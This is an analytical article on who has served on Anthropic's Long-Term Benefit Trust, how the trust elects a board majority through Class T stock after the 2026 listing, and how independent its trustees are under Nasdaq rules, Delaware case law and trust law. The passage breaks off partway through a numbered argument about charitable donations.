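# Who Sits on AI Companies' Long-Term Governance Trusts, and How Independent They Are

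## What a governance trust is and how its trustees' power reaches the company

A governance trust is a legal body that holds voting power in a company and must use it for a stated purpose, not for its own profit. The main example in the AI industry is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and, according to Anthropic, have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has given a comparable power to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

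Anthropic, which has this arrangement, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company was worth around $1.5 trillion and had raised more than $107 billion, including private placements.

Most of what outsiders know about the Trust comes from Anthropic or from lawyers who worked for the company. Some of this information can be checked. Anyone can obtain the company's charter from the state of Delaware, and a company that lists its shares in the United States must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The regulator does not vouch for the prospectus's accuracy.

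### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Their main power is electing the board of directors. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can dismiss them. The chief executive hires the managers, and together they make the ordinary decisions about products, staff and prices.

When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it explained how this division of labour pulls directors toward the shareholders' financial interests. Only shareholders may elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers have some protection because they can bargain over their terms with the company, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. If a factory poisons a river, or an AI developer releases a model that contributes to a disaster, the people harmed had no say in the decision.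 Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic argues for an unusual structure because it believes that AI may produce very large externalities and that laws and social norms have not yet adapted.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The wording of that purpose has changed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a 2021 version that committed the company to developing advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The current version commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

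A duty to balance is less strict than it sounds. In Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024), Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate". He explained that shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that put profit ahead of safety. The legal form therefore protects directors who hold back a dangerous model, but on its own it puts little pressure on them to do so.

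Anthropic said it went further because the public benefit form legally allowed directors to weigh the public interest but left them answerable only to shareholders. It wanted a second group of people who could remove a director and who had no money at stake.

### How the trustees' power travels

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A investment documents (the contracts for an early round of funding) in 2021, and revised the design over the next two years with outside lawyers and academics. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who served as the company's outside counsel, describes the result as a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law allows. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as the children of whoever set it up. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries,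 and its trustees serve a purpose instead. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers so that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with regard for the people it affects, which mirrors the company's own purpose. A Delaware trust institution also acts as a non-voting administrative trustee, separate from the five who vote, and carries out a narrow set of formal tasks that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

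The trustees' power over Anthropic comes from Class T stock, a special class that only the Trust owns. The trustees vote this stock to elect or remove certain directors, who supervise the chief executive together with the rest of the board. The trustees do not sit on the board themselves, and they have no authority over the company's staff, budgets or products. Anthropic accurately called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder".

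Suppose the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a model without adequate testing. They could not order anyone to stop, but they could put their view to the directors. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could remove the ones they had elected and choose others. The new majority could then instruct the chief executive or appoint a different one. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the company's prospectus in the same way, saying that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and acts only through the composition of the board. This process might take longer than the release schedule allowed. The new directors might also disagree with the trustees after looking into the matter, because every director must balance the three interests, whoever elected them.

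Anthropic presented the Trust as working mainly through incentives, not as an emergency brake of this sort. It wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the board would make "the decisions of consequence". A director who knows that the trustees can remove them has a reason to ask whether the company is testing future models for catastrophic risks, or protecting them well enough against hostile states, even when a rival is about to launch first. The strength of that incentive depends on whether directors believe the trustees would ever use their power to remove them.

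The trustees also have rights to information. The company must notify them before taking certain actions that could significantly alter it or its business. Morley and colleagues describe a separate agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. These rights are broader than an ordinary shareholder's, but the trustees still depend on the company for much of what they learn about it.

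A board may not be able to carry out the final step, overruling its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days pressure from staff and investors had brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, takes the episode as a sign that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. According to Time, Israel, Anthropic's own lawyer, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same could not happen there. But Anthropic also has staff with valuable shares and investors with large sums at risk, and only a real dispute would show how much influence they have.

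### From one seat in five to a majority

Anthropic gave the Trust the power to elect a majority of the board in stages. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, with each step depending on the passage of time or on how much money the company had raised. Anthropic said the design was an experiment and a gradual start left room to correct it. The company also supposed that a young firm works best with few parties to consult, and that outside checks become more important as its effects on society grow. The same arrangement added a board seat for a director whom the Series C and later investors would elect.

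Outsiders have been able to check this timetable. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong whose author obtained the charter from Delaware, includes the rule for the third seat. The Trust would gain that seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Time, which had reviewed a copy of the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the Trust was electing one of five directors and would be entitled to elect two from July and three from November. The fundraising condition was therefore met first, and the board would have made its determination in about March 2024. This gave the Trust the right to elect a majority about two and a half years before the latest date in the charter. The Trust may have filled these seats after the dates on which it became entitled to them.

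### The structure at the stock-market listing

Going public required Anthropic to rewrite its voting rules. The company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Under the October version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still elects more than half of the authorised board, and the directors it elects are called Class T directors. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

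Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the seven co-founders control through a company they own, Founder LLC. It holds the only Class F share, a new class that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director outside the Trust's four. A majority of the co-founders decides how the share votes, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported from an early copy of the filing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days, and issuing new stock cannot dilute the 50.1%, according to the same article.

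The prospectus provides for five classes of stock in all:

- Class A is the only class that the public can buy, and each share has one vote.
- Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one, and its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, has no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters.
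- Class F, the founders' single share, has no economic rights either.
- Class T has been a single share since September 2026, when Anthropic merged every thousand Class T shares into one; it has no economic rights, no expiry date and generally no vote on anything except the Trust's own directors.

The co-founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A stock. On the day of the listing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculated from the prospectus that each would individually hold 1.6% of the total voting power. The seven holdings add about 11 points, giving the co-founders roughly 61% of the general vote if they all vote alike.

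The listing on 19 November 2026 did not change any of this. According to Financial Express's summary that day, the prospectus still described two single shares, one giving the Trust its majority of the board and the other giving the founders their 50.1%. Stokel-Walker wrote the same day that the Trust fills four seats and the founders' vote fills three. That leaves no seat for a director elected by later investors alone, although there was one in 2023.

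According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it may skip some of the usual requirements. Anthropic uses this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent of management.

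In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that the Trust will run it only once enough of them have left, partly because the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He is probably right about ordinary times, since the founders manage the company, two of them sit on its board, and they win any general vote on which they agree. But the founders' Class F share cannot elect or remove a Class T director. If every director has one vote, the three directors elected by the Class F share need at least one of the Trust's four to carry a decision, and the Trust loses its majority if one of its four sides with them. One such defection would also have ended the Trust's majority when it had three seats in five.

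### Why it matters who the trustees are

Apart from asking questions and giving advice, the Trust can influence Anthropic only by choosing four directors and deciding whether to keep them. The legal documents offer little guidance on how to choose. The Trust's purpose includes profit, the public and the people the company affects, without ranking them, and trustees who own no shares cannot use the share price as a measure of success. One conscientious trustee could therefore want a veteran executive who will keep the company solvent and ahead of its rivals, while another could want a scientist who will press for delay.

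Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that handing such power to five individuals is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also could not find an explicit rule in the prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. If the board decides, the trustees will have picked most of its members. Lichtenberg reported that one of the five trustee seats was empty in late October 2026, which left four people to choose the board's majority.

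## Who has served as a trustee since 2023

Nine people have served as trustees since Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. Four were serving at the end of October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah (who chairs the Trust), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs.

| Trustee | Main post while a trustee | Main field | Joined | Left | Months served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Social enterprise (global health) | September 2023 | Still serving | 38 |
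| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action | Social enterprise (global health) | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US; later chief executive, Centre for Effective Altruism | Social enterprise (running charities) | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | AI safety | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 |
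| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | National security | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | National security | June 2025 | Still serving | 17 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Public policy (law) | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | Public policy (economics) | July 2026 | Still serving | 4 |
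| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and of astronomy, Harvard University | Natural science | October 2026 | Still serving | 1 |

The last column runs to the end of October 2026. It includes the month a trustee joined but not the month they left, so Stubbs is counted as serving a full month although his appointment became public only on 21 October.

Most of these are the dates on which changes were announced, and the changes themselves may have happened earlier. On 21 January 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", without saying when. Outsiders have had little to check the announcements against. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), pointed out on 7 October, before the prospectus appeared, that the agreement governing the Trust was not public and that the Trust did not have to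 make public filings about it.

Reports published after Stubbs's appointment are consistent with the table. Lichtenberg counted one empty seat in late October, and The Standard still named Shah as chair on 27 October. There are no known reports of a later arrival or departure, but there is less evidence after early November, so all the counts here stop at the end of October.

### The five founding trustees

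Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after what the company described as a year of searching and interviewing. Anthropic published their names and posts but did not explain the choices individually. It said the board had looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks, benefits and likely course.

Paul Christiano was the only one of the five who did technical research on AI safety for a living. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as their developers intend. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human interests.

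Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Before that, he directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and founded a centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology. He also advised the White House on technology and national security.

The other three managed charities. Shah's organisation, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, works with governments and drug makers to lower the price of medicines and improve health services in poorer countries. Before that he co-founded IDinsight, which measures whether development programmes work, and was a managing director at GiveWell, which uses such evidence to recommend charities. Bahl's organisation, Evidence Action, runs large deworming and safe-water programmes. Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, the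 legal entity for several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. By the time he left the Trust, he was running the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

Matheny left after three months because of possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano after seven months for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The three charity executives were then the only trustees for 14 months. When Bahl and Robinson finished serving, Shah credited them with building the Trust "from the ground up", which included appointing Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings as directors of Anthropic.

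### The four later appointments

From 2025 on, Anthropic explained each appointment separately, usually by linking it to one of the ways in which AI might change the world.

Richard Fontaine was appointed first, in June 2025. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, and previously worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said his appointment addressed the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. Dario Amodei linked it to his view that democratic countries must keep the lead in responsible AI development.

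Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar was a justice of California's Supreme Court before he became president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He had served in three US presidential administrations and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grant-maker. He also had more direct experience of AI policy than most of his colleagues, having led California's working group on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, jointly with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Shah cited AI's current role in competition between states as the reason for choosing him, while Daniela Amodei stressed his ability to work across law, government, universities and technology. When he was appointed, Cuéllar planned to return to Stanford University in July 2026. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

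Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including during the 2008 financial crisis. He was an academic economist for more than two decades before entering government, and he shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises. In its announcement, Anthropic said he would help the company anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies. It said he would also contribute to its economic research, a task unrelated to electing directors.

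CNA describes Christopher Stubbs as an experimental physicist. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and he was the first project scientist of what became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and is a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing view in his field, at a time when AI is starting to change how scientists work. Shah pointed to his experience of leading large scientific projects. Stubbs had also written that researchers may be unable to reproduce work done with AI if a model answers the same question differently each time, a problem relevant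 to Anthropic's products.

These reasons come from an interested party. Anthropic says the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, and one of its co-founders publicly praised each of the four. The praise may be sincere but may not explain why the trustees chose these candidates over others. Most of it concerns the advice a new trustee could give on security, economics or science, and it is hard to tell from a distinguished career in another field whether someone would be good at judging directors.

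Seven of the nine trustees were running another organisation, or had founded one, when they joined. The other two, Bernanke and Stubbs, may have more time for the Trust than a chief executive does, and no institution of their own whose interests could conflict with Anthropic's.

### How many of the five seats were filled

The departures and arrivals give the following record, with each month counted by the rule used for the roster.

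| Period | Trustees in place | Months |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2023 | 5 | 3 |
| December 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| April 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 14 |
| June to December 2025 | 4 | 7 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| August and September 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 4 | 1 |

The Trust had all five members in 3 of 38 months. It averaged 3.5 trustees and most often had three, for a total of 22 months. At least one seat has been empty since Matheny left in December 2023, and the trustees did not make their first appointment until 18 months after he left.

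A different starting date would raise these figures somewhat. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority of the board within four years, so the charter's deadline of 24 May 2027 suggests a start in May 2023. If the first five trustees took their seats then, four months before the public announcement, the Trust was full for 7 of 42 months, or 17% of the time, and averaged 3.6 members. The average would be lower if Bahl and Robinson stopped serving before January 2026.

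Anthropic has said it wants a full Trust. When Bernanke's arrival in July 2026 brought the number of trustees to four, the company planned to appoint a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which cites Bloomberg. Cuéllar's departure a month later opened a second vacancy. Stubbs filled one of the two, so the Trust again had four trustees going into the stock-market listing.

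The Trust has had vacancies since it became entitled to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, which happened in November 2024 by the dates that Time reported. In the 24 months from then to October 2026, it had three members for 15 months and four for the other nine. If a simple majority of the sitting trustees is enough for a decision, two people could have decided who held most of the board seats during those 15 months. With four trustees, a vote on whether to remove a director could tie.

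Five trustees have left. Matheny served 3 months, Christiano and Cuéllar 7 each, and Bahl and Robinson 28 each. The median of 7 months describes the group better than the average of just under 15, since nobody served close to the average. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees serve one-year terms, so Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left before the end of a first term. Bahl and Robinson would have been renewed twice if the one-year rule still applied.

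Most of the sitting trustees' experience of the Trust now belongs to its chair, Shah, who has served in all 38 months. The other three have 22 months between them, most of which are Fontaine's. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, two of the four people responsible for choosing most of its board had been trustees for about four months or less. New trustees can learn, and one of them, a former central-bank chairman, has probably been through harder meetings than most people have. But they depend on Shah and the company for any account of what the Trust asked or was promised before mid-2025.

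### The mix of fields, compared with what Anthropic says it wants

In 2023 Anthropic described trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 says the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body of financially disinterested trustees with expertise in the same four areas, and Financial Express found the same list in the amended version.

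Any comparison with the actual members depends on how one counts, because several of them fit two fields. The roster gives each person one field, the one closest to their main post while a trustee. It treats "social enterprise" broadly, as running an organisation with a social aim. On that rule the numbers are:

| Field | September 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 | 0 |
| National security | 1 | 1 |
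| Public policy | 0 | 1 |
| Social enterprise | 3 | 1 |
| Outside Anthropic's list | 0 | 1 |

If a looser rule let each trustee count for a second field, Matheny would also count for public policy because of RAND's work, and the founding group would cover all four areas. In the 2026 group, Fontaine would also count for public policy and Stubbs for national security through JASON, but the group would still have nobody in AI safety.

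Some of these labels are debatable. Robinson could be counted under AI safety because his organisations supported people who work on AI risk, but they also supported many other causes, and his job was to manage charities. Cuéllar could be counted there too for his work on California's frontier-model group, but that work was about how governments should regulate AI companies, which is closer to public policy. If both keep the roster's labels, no trustee has had AI safety as a main field since Christiano left in April 2024, a gap of 31 of the 38 months.

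Anthropic's descriptions of the sitting trustees reflect the change, although its description of the intended Trust does not. When Bernanke joined, the company described the four members' experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. It did not mention AI safety, which comes first in the prospectus's list. The reason given for the broader mix in the 2025 and 2026 announcements is that advanced AI will affect much more than technology and business, from health to international security. On this view, the trustees should understand the parts of society that AI will disrupt, and can leave the inner workings of the models to Anthropic's staff and directors.

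Mowshowitz is less generous, writing that the Trust continues to look like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". Judged by the members' careers, he is right about late 2026, and they miss a standard that Anthropic set for itself. But careers are an imperfect guide to what people know. Shah has had three years to question Anthropic's safety staff, and may now understand AI safety better than his main job suggests. The trustees could settle the matter by filling the empty fifth seat with an AI safety specialist, which would restore all four fields under either way of counting.

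## What it means for a trustee to be independent

An AI safety specialist in the fifth seat would fill the Trust's gap in expertise, but might also have closer ties to Anthropic than a central banker or an astrophysicist does. Independence is harder to judge from a career than expertise is, because it depends on who the trustee is supposed to be independent of and what decision they are making.

A trustee can be considered independent of a person for a given decision if that person cannot reward or punish the trustee for it, and if no other tie would lead a reasonable observer to expect the trustee to favour that person. By this definition, a trustee can be independent for one vote and not for the next. Suppose Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on defence policy, had to decide whether to keep a director who opposed selling Claude to the armed forces. Any ties he had to the Pentagon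 or to weapons makers would bear on that decision, but they would hardly matter if the director were accused of neglecting the risk of engineered viruses.

### Independent of whom

Several parties have reasons to care how the trustees vote, and each could have a different kind of hold over them.

| Party | What it might want from the trustees | Possible hold over a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Directors who will not overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Fees, information, a later job |
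| Co-founders | Directors who share their view of the mission | Friendship, gifts to the trustee's employer |
| Investors | Directors who protect the share price | Shares, business with the trustee's employer |
| Donors to the trustee's employer | Whatever suits their own holdings and beliefs | The next grant |
| Governments | Directors who favour, or resist, particular sales and rules | Contracts, public appointments |

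Anthropic's co-founders fit the first four rows because they manage the company, own shares in it and have promised to give away much of their wealth. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it called the trustees independent of "the company's management and investors". This covers independence from the founders as managers and shareholders, but not as donors, and it doesn't cover independence from governments.

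The word "independent" covers four conditions, and a trustee can meet some without meeting the others. The narrowest is having no financial stake, meaning the trustee owns no shares and receives none of the profits. Anthropic calls this being financially disinterested. Outsiders could verify it from a trustee's financial records without judging anyone's character.

A trustee also needs a secure seat, because even someone with no shares would have a reason to please a company that could drop them at the end of a short term. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, although they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. A contract could also limit how trustees use their position. In early October 2026, loops pointed out that Anthropic's charter implied that the company had a non-public voting agreement with the Trust, which might require the Trust to choose directors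 in certain ways. Private companies' voting agreements commonly end when the shares are listed, so any such limit may have lapsed.

Personal and career ties can still sway a trustee who has both of these protections. The trustee might be an old friend of a founder, for example, or hope to work at Anthropic later. Such ties vary in strength, and most people with useful knowledge of AI have a few.

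Willingness to dissent can be judged only by what people do. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he voted with other directors to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. As an employee, he would have failed any formal test of independence from management, but he still dissented, though he publicly expressed regret within days. The opposite case is at least as likely. A trustee at Anthropic could have no financial stake in the company, hold a secure seat and know nobody who works there, yet accept every candidate the founders suggested because the founders know the company better. The founders would then greatly influence the choice of directors without formally controlling it.

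### Nasdaq's rule for directors

Stock exchanges need a test that thousands of companies can apply, so they rely heavily on numbers. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, defines an independent director in Listing Rule 5605. The company's board must decide that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. Some facts also disqualify a director whatever the board thinks, including these:

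- The company has employed the director within the past three years.
- The director or a close relative has received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve consecutive months of the past three years. Pay for serving on the board does not count, and there are a few other exceptions.
- The director or a close relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that does substantial business with the company. The limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's gross revenue, whichever is greater, in the current financial year or any of the past three.

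Under Nasdaq's guidance, owning shares does not by itself prevent a board from finding a director independent. Nasdaq's independence rule is mainly meant to protect shareholders from managers, and a director who owns shares has the same financial interest as other shareholders. The job of Anthropic's trustees includes protecting the public from decisions that shareholders might like, so it makes sense that Anthropic holds them to a stricter standard on share ownership than Nasdaq applies to directors.

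The limit on payments to organisations also seems to cover gifts to charities. It exempts gifts that a company makes automatically to match its employees' donations, which would be largely unnecessary if charitable gifts never counted as payments. Under this limit, a charity with revenue of $30 million could receive up to $1.5 million from the company in a year without disqualifying its chief executive, and a university with revenue of $6 billion could receive up to $300 million.

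If the rule applied to trustees, the limit would affect Neil Buddy Shah and Fontaine, who run their organisations. It would not affect Bernanke, a fellow at Brookings, or Christopher Stubbs, a professor at Harvard, because neither is an executive officer there. The three-year period also covers only the past, so if a trustee later took a job at the company, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did, the job would not count against votes the trustee had already cast.

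### Delaware's test and the Stanford professors

Delaware's courts take a less mechanical approach. They consider whether a particular director could decide a particular matter on its merits, given all the director's ties to the people involved. The best-known example is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, which the state's Court of Chancery decided in 2003.

Shareholders had accused four directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares while knowing that bad results were coming. Oracle appointed two new directors, both Stanford University professors, as a committee to decide whether to pursue the claims. Hector Garcia-Molina was a computer scientist, and Joseph Grundfest was a law professor and former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission. After a long investigation, they concluded that the company should drop the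 case.

Neither professor had a financial stake in the outcome, and both had tenure. But one of the accused directors, the economist Michael Boskin, also taught at Stanford and had once taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford graduate who had given the university millions of dollars, personally and through a family foundation. Ellison's foundation had also given Stanford millions, and he had been considering much larger gifts.

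The judge, Leo Strine, did not accuse the professors of bad faith, and he accepted that the university would not dismiss them for suing its donors. But he thought the ties would still weigh on anyone deciding whether to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of serious wrongdoing. He wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", meaning that people care about their standing in a community as well as their income. The committee had to prove its independence and failed to, so the case continued.

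Two later rulings limit what one can take from the decision. The same court eventually ruled for the defendants on the trading claims, so the committee may well have reached the right answer. A person who lacks independence can still be correct, but others have less reason to rely on their word. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a case about the directors of Martha Stewart's media company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that ordinary friendships and shared social circles did not make directors dependent on her. The shareholder in that case had to prove that the directors were not independent, whereas the committee in *Oracle* had to prove its own independence. Similar ties can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on who has the burden of proof.

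Delaware brought the two approaches closer in March 2025 by amending its corporation statute. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, a court must now presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which they are not a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. A case like Oracle's might be harder to win today if the amendment covered the transaction.

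### Whether these tests bind the trustees

Neither test applies directly to the trustees. Nasdaq's definition covers directors of listed companies, whereas the trustees vote a class of stock, and Nasdaq does not require the people who vote a company's stock to be independent of its management. The definition does cover the four directors elected by the Trust, but Anthropic, as a controlled company, does not need a majority of independent directors. The law still requires it to have an independent audit committee.

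Oracle is a decision about company directors, but a court reviewing a trustee's conduct would start from trust law, which has its own rules against conflicts of interest, and from the trust agreement, which can relax those rules. Morley and colleagues explain that the agreement gives the right to enforce the Trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They mention no similar right for the public. So the parties most clearly able to challenge a trustee for being too close to Anthropic are the company and its large investors, who would have little reason to object.

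The tests are still useful for comparison. Nasdaq's numbers show roughly how much money experienced regulators consider too much. Oracle is the closer analogy, because the trustees also have to judge people with whom they may share colleagues, causes and donors. Whether a trustee would count as independent depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. A body that asks the public to trust it because it is independent should probably bear that burden, as Oracle's committee did.

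### No equity, no profit share and pay for time

Anthropic's account of its trustees' finances has become more specific. In 2023, Anthropic described arrangements "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest" and called the members financially disinterested. In January 2026, when it introduced Cuéllar, it wrote that new trustees had no financial stake in the company. In its July announcement, it said that trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits, and are paid only for their time and service, and it gave this as the reason they are independent of management and investors. These facts are good evidence that trustees have no financial stake, but they do not show whether a trustee's seat is secure or what personal ties the trustee has.

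The Trust's stock creates no financial stake either. The original Class T shares carried a very small financial claim, according to Morley and colleagues, but the current shares carry none.

Anthropic's listing has made it harder for trustees to own literally no equity in the company. Funds that track large American companies are likely to buy its shares, so a trustee with ordinary retirement savings might own a little of Anthropic without choosing to. The trustee may already own some of Amazon and Google, which hold large stakes in Anthropic. These amounts would usually be too small to matter, but shares held by a spouse or child could matter more. Nasdaq's rule counts payments to close relatives, whereas Anthropic's published statements refer only to the trustees themselves.

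The announcements do not disclose how much the trustees are paid or who pays them. Neither the cover of the October prospectus nor the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, gives a figure. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) went through the 33 documents that accompanied the October filing. His list includes a contract on directors' pay but no separate contract on trustees' pay. It also includes the trust agreement, the most likely place for any provision on trustees' pay.

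It is reasonable to pay trustees something for their time. Without pay, the seats would go to people who are already rich or whose employers let them do the work on paid time, and those employers may have interests of their own. Pay for time also doesn't rise with the share price, so it gives a trustee no direct reason to prefer a faster release.

A fee gives trustees a reason to keep the seat, and how strong a reason depends on facts that Anthropic's announcements omit. The same fee could be trivial to one trustee and a third of another's income. If Anthropic can change the fee from year to year, it has a mild way to show displeasure. It would not have this option if the trust agreement fixed the amount or a separate fund paid the fee.

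Whether a fee above Nasdaq's $120,000 limit would disqualify a trustee depends on how one classifies the trustee's work. Nasdaq exempts pay for board service, whatever the amount, so the fee would pass if the work is treated as equivalent to board service, but not if it is treated as ordinary advice to the company. The distinction matters for Bernanke, who is also meant to help with Anthropic's economic research. There is no indication that he is paid separately for this, but helping management with its research is a different service from judging the directors who oversee management.

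### Money that reaches a trustee's employer

A trustee who owns no shares may still work for an organisation that hopes for donations from shareholders. The sums are now very large. The Straits Times reported, in an AI-generated summary above a Reuters article, that Anthropic's leaders had pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching the employees' donations.

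According to figures that Financial Express took from the amended prospectus, the seven co-founders together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares on 30 September 2026, including some stock options. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $141 billion, so the founders' part of the giving, at 80%, would be about $113 billion. The real figure will depend on the share price when they give, the cost of exercising the options, and whether they keep a promise that the public may be unable to enforce.

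On 18 October 2026, Anthropic presented a proposal to put 5% of its shares into a fund that could donate to nonprofits or support its mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the fund would hold about $75 billion. Rijo's list of exhibits also includes a contract on donation matching.

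Most of this money has probably yet to reach any charity. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares in the listing, worth about $2 billion. But shares that were once hard to sell now have a public market, so charities have good reason to start thinking about them.

Some charities already own Anthropic shares. Rijo found that Amodei votes the shares of two charitable stockholders under two irrevocable proxies, documents that permanently transfer the right to vote. A trustee employed by either charity would have an interest in Anthropic's share price through their employer, even if they owned no shares themselves.

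The general argument that such money compromises a trustee has four steps:

1. People who run an organisation care about its income, because its staff, its programmes and their own reputations depend on it.
2. The organisation receives gifts, or has a realistic chance of receiving them, from people or funds whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares.
3. The trustee's decisions can affect those gifts. A founder might resent the removal of a director and give elsewhere, and any decision that lowered the share price would leave all such donors with less to give.
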